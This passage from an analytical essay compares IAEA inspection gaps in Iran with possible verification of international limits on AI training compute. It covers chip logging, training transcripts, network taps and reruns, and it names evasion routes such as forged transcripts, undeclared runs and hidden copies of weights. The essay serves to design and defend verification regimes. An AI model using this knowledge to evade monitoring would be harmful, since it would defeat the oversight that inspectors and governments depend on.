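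Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, bases this on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on events that make an obligation impossible to perform and the other on a fundamental change of circumstances. Najafi also points out that the IAEA itself stopped inspections and withdrew its staff for safety reasons, and says that the United States resumed its attacks after a memorandum signed in June 2026.

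The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", but maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". In February 2026 Grossi cited Article 3, which requires both sides to cooperate, and told Iran that it could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The agreement stays in force as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both sides must agree to any amendment.

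This does not fully answer Iran's argument, which relies on general treaty law as well as the text of the agreement. But under the Vienna Convention, a temporary impossibility can justify suspension only while it lasts. In principle, either side could take the question to arbitration, unless it concerned the Board's Article 19 finding.

The four Western powers say no state should be allowed to "stonewall" the agency. In a statement published by the UK Government, they accept that safety concerns have affected inspections but say there is no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. Najafi says safe access is "materially impossible". Both could be right, because a tunnel that is free of radiation and structurally sound can still be bombed. The United States is in an awkward position because it is demanding access and is one of the two countries that carried out the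 attacks.

Iran's case for refusing visits is strongest at bombed sites while attacks continue. Its case for also withholding the written report looks weaker, though a list of where each cylinder is stored would help anyone planning another strike. In 2021, Iran alleged that someone had used IAEA cameras to plan an attack, which the agency denied. Tehran also suspects that Israel obtained information from the IAEA about nuclear scientists it assassinated, according to *Iranian Foreign Minister Says IAEA Resolution 'Disrupts' Cooperation*, an article on the news site Antiwar.com.

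That suspicion doesn't prove there was a leak, but Iran has reason to worry even without one. Article 5 of the agreement obliges the IAEA to protect confidential information, but allows it to give the Board specific details when its work requires this. The United States sits on the Board, which in November 2025 asked for reports on where the uranium is. Article 8 lets Iran ask that inspectors examine sensitive design information only in Iran. A similar arrangement for cylinder locations might reduce the risk, though inspectors would still have to report something to the Board.

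If Iran's legal argument is right, Iran has an excuse for at least some of the access it has withheld since June 2025. Inspectors still could not rule out diversion, because the reason for their absence does not change what they can verify. The argument also could not excuse Iran's earlier failures. The Board found Iran non-compliant before the attacks began, although Iran's foreign ministry said that the alleged non-compliance stems from them, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

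Najafi also objected that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material in Iran. This would be a good reply to a charge of diversion, but the Board had charged Iran with failing to cooperate. After the referral, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, so Iran's cooperation remains conditional.

### How much should a refusal shift belief?

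Refusing access is evidence of concealment only if a state with something to hide is more likely to refuse than a state without. As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state is hiding nuclear material from inspectors. A concealing state would refuse access 90 percent of the time, and an innocent state under threat of attack would refuse 60 percent of the time.

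Out of 1,000 such states, 100 are concealing material and 90 of those refuse. Of the 900 innocent states, 540 refuse. That makes 630 refusals, of which 90 come from concealing states:

chance of concealment after a refusal = 90 ÷ (90 + 540) ≈ 14 percent

If the innocent states faced no threat and refused only 10 percent of the time, each group would refuse 90 times, and the chance would rise to 50 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the innocent states' behaviour.

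| How often an innocent state would refuse | Chance of concealment after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 percent | 25 percent |
| 60 percent | 14 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent |

The cause of a gap therefore matters. When bombing forces inspectors to leave, their departure reveals almost nothing about whether the state is hiding material, because they would have left either way. A later refusal to readmit them can reveal more, depending on what an innocent government would do in the same position. Najafi says that no country could give access during continuing military operations. If that is true, the refusal should not change anyone's estimate of whether the state is hiding material. If nothing technical prevents inspections, as Western governments claim, an innocent state would usually agree to them, and the refusal should count for much more.

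A government that refuses in March because it fears an attack will probably refuse in April for the same reason, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Treating 17 monthly refusals as independent evidence would overstate the chance, raising it from 10 percent to about 99 percent even with the threatened state's figures. A refusal that persisted after the threat had clearly ended would be much stronger evidence.

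A state's agreement to an inspection would also be informative. With the threatened state's figures, 10 concealing states and 360 innocent ones would let inspectors in, so the chance of concealment would fall to about 3 percent before inspectors took any measurements.

The result also depends on the starting figure. Someone who started at 30 percent because of the unresolved questions about Iran's older activities would end up at 39 percent after a refusal by a threatened state. The calculation also leaves out how the attacks may have changed Iran's intentions. A government that did not want to hide uranium before it was bombed might want to afterwards, either to protect the material or to build a weapon.

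### Why a low probability can still be urgent

Concealment is unlikely at 14 percent, but the stock at issue is more than ten significant quantities. If an undetected diversion would do 1,000 times as much harm as pressing for an urgent inspection, and pressing would prevent that harm one time in ten, then it is worthwhile whenever the chance of diversion is above 1 percent. If we treat concealment as diversion for simplicity, the chance was 10 percent before any refusal, which was already a strong case for urgency. Grossi can therefore call the lack of access a "serious proliferation concern" without implying that Iran has probably diverted anything.

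More drastic responses need stronger evidence. If a measure were certain to prevent the diversion but did 300 times as much harm as pressing for an inspection, it would be justified only if the chance of diversion were above 30 percent. In this example, a refusal by an unthreatened state would put the chance at 50 percent, which is high enough, but a refusal by a threatened state would leave it well below 30 percent.

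## If monitoring of AI computing lapsed, what would be lost, and which logs would limit the loss?

If inspectors lost sight of a large AI data centre for a month, they could recount its chips when they returned, but examining the chips would not reveal what they had computed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts nuclear sites, where inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, with data centres, which hold no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing. Inspectors could learn about the missing month only from records made at the time.

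No international agreement limits AI computing yet, so a lapse in monitoring is still hypothetical. Interest in verifying such an agreement is growing. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds monitoring equipment.

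### What would inspectors check?

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers do this on thousands of specialised chips that work together, and they measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Several proposals would limit that number. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a group of countries in capping it.

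*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework into four tasks for inspectors. The first two are to verify that the declared models and outputs came from the declared computing, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The other two concern what an operator leaves out. Inspectors have to account for all the computing in known data centres, and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A gap in monitoring harms these last two tasks more, because an operator can still hand over records of declared work afterwards.

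Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. This spares small firms and home computers, but small violations would go unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that progress in distributed training may let several small clusters do the work of one large one, which would weaken any such cut-off.

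The speed of detection also matters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for detection before a country gains a meaningful advantage, which is the same idea as the timeliness goal for nuclear material.

### The proposal that later designs build on

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a three-part scheme for inspectors to monitor training runs through the chips that perform them. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model from 2022.

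Software built into each chip would pause the work and copy the weights then in memory, at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The operator would keep the copy, and the software would log a cryptographic commitment to it, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. Developers split a large model across many chips, so each copy would hold only a fragment of it.

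At the data centre, the operator would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model from various points in the run. For every fragment that inspectors found, the operator would have to produce the transcript of a run that would have produced it. An undeclared run would leave fragments that match no transcript.

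Finally, governments would keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, check each one's serial number and log, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit regards a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt. As with Iran, how strong an indication it is would depend on how often innocent operators would also refuse.

Sampling chips keeps the work manageable. Shavit calculated that for an owner of 100,000 chips, inspecting about 60 a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within 30 days. This assumes each chip saves a fragment every ten days on average. Shavit estimated that catching smaller runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million faster chips worldwide would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

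The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a fragment saved before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors can compensate by halving the threshold they test against. But if the chips stop logging for a month, inspectors cannot make up for the gap, because even inspecting all 100,000 chips afterwards would turn up no fragments from that month.

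### What exists and what is only a proposal

Later designs differ mainly in where they place the monitor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure hardware on or beside each chip that would let developers prove claims about their computing without revealing secrets. This hardware is still only a design, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) still lists as research needs the processor at its centre and reliable methods for that processor to judge whether a use is allowed.

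*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead of the chips. Network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. They would send inspectors only fingerprints of the traffic, and the operator would keep the data. Nobody has yet built the complete device.

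A simpler approach limits how fast small groups of chips can exchange data with other groups. Large training runs need fast links between many chips, while inference (answering users' requests) needs them much less. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirmed that such limits affect training and inference differently.

| Component | What exists | What is missing |
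|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Serial numbers and physical inspection | A directory of owners that rival states accept |
| Security features on chips | Commercial versions | Versions that rival states can trust |
| Network taps | Commercial taps and a pilot on one rack | A complete, attack-tested device |
| Rerunning of records | Small demonstrations and a pilot | Reliable detection of forged training transcripts |
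| Limits on links between chips | Experiments and a prototype | Proof that they withstand evasion at full scale |
| Flexible guarantees | Designs | A working processor |

Amodo is building the pilot in the table, which combines network taps with rerunning on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a testbed with H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

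*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that verifying rules for data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. That seems right for now, because a successful pilot on a rack or two is weak evidence that verification would work at a site with 100,000 chips and against a government trying to cheat.

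### Chips can be counted again

AI chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because they are the equipment that makes the product and a missing one can keep working elsewhere. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips disappeared during a monitoring gap, they could carry out 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days at a typical rate of use.

Even so, chips would be easier to trace than Iran's centrifuges. Each chip has a unique number, often burned into it at the factory. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors could monitor those factories to establish how many chips exist, then compare the total with what owners declare.

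The starting inventory would be incomplete, however. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them.

Chip use during a gap is a flow, and inspectors would find it harder to reconstruct than past enrichment. In South Africa, inspectors could measure the enrichment plant's depleted uranium years later. A training run leaves nothing comparable. It uses electricity, but so does any other heavy use of the same chips, and a chip that spent the gap training a prohibited model would look the same afterwards as one that spent it answering customers' questions.

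### How much could 100,000 chips compute in a month?

Inspectors could still calculate an upper limit, as they can for an unmonitored enrichment plant. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Shavit assumes for training. If 100,000 such chips run for 30 days and achieve 40 percent of that speed, then:

operations = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶

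The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Exceeding either threshold only brings the developer extra duties, but an international limit might use similar figures. One unmonitored month at this site would be just enough to reach California's threshold, which is ten times the EU's.

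| Chips at 40 percent use | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

Monthly checks, which the IAEA considers adequate for highly enriched uranium, would be too infrequent for a large data centre if the limit were 10²⁵ operations.

The 40 percent is a realistic rate of use. For a strict upper limit, inspectors would have to assume that the chips ran at full speed, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁶. Newer chips are faster, so they would give a higher limit. The lower limit is zero, since the chips may have been idle or doing permitted work.

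Other evidence can narrow this range. If electricity records show that the chips were idle for 20 of the 30 days, the estimate at 40 percent use falls to 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would rule out a complete run of 10²⁶ operations within the gap, but not one of 10²⁵. The operator could also have finished a larger run during the gap that had started before it.

### A copied model leaves nothing missing

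Nuclear accountancy relies on uranium not being in two places at once. If somebody takes 20 kg from a store, the store is 20 kg short. An AI model is a file, and copying it leaves the original unchanged, so after a gap in monitoring, inspectors could find every declared model in place and still not know whether any had been copied.

Hiding a copy is also far easier than hiding cylinders. A one-terabyte model, the size Cankaya and colleagues use as an example, fits on a portable drive. Shavit warns that anyone with the weights of a prohibited model can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. A state could hand over one copy of such a model and keep another, and no later inventory would reveal the second copy.

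Researchers are working on a partial remedy. Inspectors would fill a machine's entire memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them quickly enough, it must still be storing the random data and has no room for anything else. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from June 2026, estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. The experiments are at an early stage, and even a perfect version would cover only the machines that inspectors know about, so it would miss data on a hidden drive.

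A gap in computing records can therefore do permanent harm even if it lasts only a few weeks and monitoring then resumes in full. After the gap, inspectors could limit only how models are used. They could monitor the thousands of chips needed to serve a large model to millions of people, but they would probably miss a few copies that a small group used for cyberattacks or weapons research.

### Rerunning a training record

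Inspectors can test a record of past computing by repeating the computation with the same starting point, settings and data, which should give almost the same result. They can't check a centrifuge plant's records this way, because running the plant again would produce new uranium without revealing what the plant did last year.

The method comes from proof of learning, a technique other researchers devised to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Suppose an operator saves 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals during a run. Inspectors choose one at random, say number 412, load it, and train it on the data that the transcript lists for the next interval. If the transcript is true, they should arrive at something very close to checkpoint 413. They repeat this for other intervals. Each check takes a thousandth of the computation used in the original run.

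If a share *p* of the intervals is false and inspectors check *n* of them, then:

chance of finding at least one false interval = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the intervals are false, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one, and they take 6 percent as much computing as the original run. If 1 percent are false, inspectors need about 300 checks for the same chance, which take 30 percent as much computing as the run. Cankaya points out that the number of checks does not grow with the total amount of computing, so shorter intervals reduce the computing needed for each check. If the operator saved 100,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000, 300 checks would take 0.3 percent as much computing as the run. But at one terabyte each, the checkpoints would take up 100,000 terabytes instead of 1,000.

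#### Inexact results

Two runs from the same starting point gradually diverge because chips round numbers and can add them in different orders. Inspectors therefore have to accept a result that is close but not identical, which leaves some room for cheating.

This problem is shrinking. Cankaya argues that a computation can be repeated exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. A demonstration reproduced the arithmetic of a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Cankaya and colleagues add that in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a leading model's computations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. Most of this evidence concerns inference, and training across tens of thousands of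 chips may be harder to repeat.

#### Forged transcripts

Researchers have already found ways to defeat the original form of proof of learning. A government would be even harder to guard against, because it would know the true transcript and could spend more on the forgery than the run cost. Shavit proposes that operators commit to the settings and data before training, when they cannot yet know what weights the run will produce. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data is generated during the run.

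A gap in monitoring removes this protection if nobody receives the commitments, because the operator can take as long as it likes to compose a transcript afterwards.

#### Runs that the operator leaves out

Even a perfect rerun establishes only that the declared work happened as described. In Shavit's scheme, the random fragments on the chips would expose anything else, but after a lapse in logging there are no fragments. Inspectors would have to fall back on a balance:

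unexplained operations = operations the chips could have performed − operations in verified records

Suppose power records suggest that 100,000 chips carried out about 10²⁶ operations during a 30-day gap. The operator produces transcripts for 8 × 10²⁵ of them, and every interval that inspectors rerun matches. The remaining 2 × 10²⁵ operations are too few for a complete run of 10²⁶, but they are twice the EU's threshold, so inspectors still couldn't rule out a prohibited run if that threshold were the limit.

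This balance can also mislead inspectors. The operator might have done the declared training a month earlier, on chips that inspectors did not know about, and could now be presenting the transcript to hide a secret run. A state exploits the same weakness when it borrows uranium from another facility for the length of an inspection.

### Which logs would limit the loss?

Each requirement below would help inspectors answer a question they would face after a gap in monitoring, but only if it was in place before the gap began.

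#### A verified chip baseline

Any estimate of what a site could have computed depends on the number of chips and their speed. If the inventory lists 100,000 chips but the site has 125,000, the estimated maximum for a 30-day gap at 40 percent use would be 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, when the true maximum is 1.3 × 10²⁶. Inspectors should therefore confirm on site the chips' serial numbers, types and locations before any limit takes effect.

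They should also record how the chips are connected. If a site has physical limits on the links between small groups of chips, and inspectors find the seals on the linking equipment intact after a gap, they have good evidence that nobody used the site for one large training run. Like a seal on a cylinder, these seals work without power and with nobody present. They would not show what the chips did within each group.

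#### Periodic commitments to models and run records

Commitments fix the content of a record before the operator knows which parts inspectors will check. They should be frequent enough that the computing done between two of them is small compared with the limit. At 40 percent use, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a day missing from the record represents about a third of the EU threshold, and a missing hour represents a little over 1 percent.

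A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date, but it doesn't stop an operator from presenting old work as new. To prevent this, inspectors could publish an unpredictable number every day and require the operator to use it when setting up each run. A transcript that contains the number for 4 March cannot describe a run that began in February.

#### Independent measurements of power or network traffic

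The operator's records cannot show a run that the operator left out. A power meter can at least show that the chips were working when the records list them as idle. Network taps give more detail, because the traffic includes the data and results of the work, but they are more complicated and intrusive.

It would be best to have both, provided that they don't depend on the same equipment. A meter at the grid connection might keep recording when the operator disconnects everything inside the building, but it can't rule out computing that uses less power than its margin of error. With an error of 2 percent, a site that performs 10²⁶ operations a month could hide 2 × 10²⁴ a month, or 10²⁵ in five months.

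#### Copies outside the operator's sole control

Iran's custody of the IAEA's camera recordings shows the risk of letting one party hold the only copy. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that developers need not be the only ones to hold records of which model ran and what it did. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

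In Cankaya's design, inspectors hold the fingerprints and the operator holds the data, which never leave the site even in encrypted form. The fingerprints let inspectors detect altered data. If the operator deletes the data, inspectors can still prove that a record existed, and the operator fails the check, but nobody can recover the record's contents. A second copy on site, in storage that both sides have sealed, would protect against accidents, but the operator could still refuse access to it. Only a copy held elsewhere would remain available after a refusal. Operators would resist that most, so an agreement might require it only for the records of the largest runs.

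#### State-of-health signals

When a tap sends nothing, it may have failed, somebody may have cut the cable, or the data centre may be idle. Each device should therefore send a short signed message at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report, so that inspectors learn of a failure within minutes and know when the gap began.

Unlike centrifuges, chips could also be made to stop working when monitoring lapses. In one version of Shavit's scheme, a chip sends its fingerprint to a central server and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it, so a failed connection leaves no unmonitored work to reconstruct. However, a faulty server could shut down hospitals' and banks' AI services, and whoever controls the server could do so on purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

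#### Retention periods

Cankaya and colleagues propose that operators store the data for as long as the agreement requires. A period of 30 or 90 days would be far too short, because disputes over access can last much longer, as the one over Iran's uranium has.

Any fixed retention period also gives an operator a reason to delay inspectors' access. A safer rule would pause the period whenever inspectors lose access, so that the operator may not delete anything from before or during the gap until inspectors have examined it. The fingerprints take up very little space, and both sides could keep them permanently.

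#### Rules for declaring and bounding a gap

Small failures would be frequent. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips. From this, Cankaya and colleagues calculate one failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day. Comparable figures for monitoring equipment do not exist yet, but rules that treated every fault as a violation would be unworkable.

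Rules that excused every fault would be no better. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either technical error or deliberate evasion. The draft leaves open what those steps should be. The nuclear cases suggest a few:

- The gap runs from the last authentic record to the first new one, whatever the operator says about when the fault occurred.
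- Inspectors calculate the most computing that could have taken place, assuming full speed unless independent measurements show less.
- If the result is above an agreed fraction of the limit, the operator must produce its records for rerunning and admit inspectors by a fixed date.
- Whatever remains unexplained stays on the books and counts towards later gaps.

The last rule is necessary because an operator can pause a training run and resume it later. At 40 percent use, three one-day gaps at a site with 100,000 chips would together allow just over 10²⁵ operations. Gaps at different sites also add up, since an operator can easily copy a checkpoint from one site to another.

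Large losses of chips need their own rule. Shavit proposes an investigation whenever an owner reports that many have been lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Inspectors might never be able to disprove the claim, as with Iran's bombed cylinders, and would then have to count the missing chips as still working.

### Confidentiality, security and cost

A developer's weights, data and methods may be worth billions, and rival governments would like to have them. Fingerprints alone reveal almost nothing about the data, but someone eventually has to examine the records themselves. The usual proposal is a small isolated computing facility that reruns the selected work and releases only a verdict. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. According to Cankaya, researchers have built devices that analyse secret measurements of warheads and show inspectors only whether the object passed.

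Neither side can trust the other's electronics. Cankaya reports that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. A modified chip can be almost impossible to detect, even under an electron microscope. Cankaya proposes that each side run the checks on its own hardware, with a verdict released only if the results agree. The shared parts would be simple optical components that both sides can inspect, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light. This approach is sensible, but nobody has tested the whole arrangement against a capable attacker.

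Monitoring equipment could also make a data centre less secure, since every new device is a possible way in for attackers. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips would help anyone planning to sabotage or bomb them. This is a serious objection, as it is for Iran's uranium, and a reason to give inspectors the locations in stages or restrict who may see the full list. It is a weaker reason to refuse commitments, because they contain no locations and the operator can check them before they leave the site.

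Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer, at least for inference. Cankaya and colleagues expect storing the captured traffic to add negligibly to a data centre's costs, and a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya thinks the whole system would be politically acceptable only if it cost less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These are estimates and targets, since nobody has run such a system at full scale.

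Training takes more resources to monitor because of the checkpoints and reruns. Shavit observes that operators would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent, and that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply. An agreement could reduce the overhead by requiring frequent fingerprints for all runs and full checkpoints only for runs above, say, a tenth of the limit. Inspectors would then depend on the fingerprints and power records to show that a supposedly small run really was small.

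Baker and colleagues also recommend sources of evidence that need no new equipment, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The reliability of this evidence is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. But it could be especially valuable after a gap in monitoring, since the people who worked at a data centre will remember something of what it was doing while all the monitoring devices were off.
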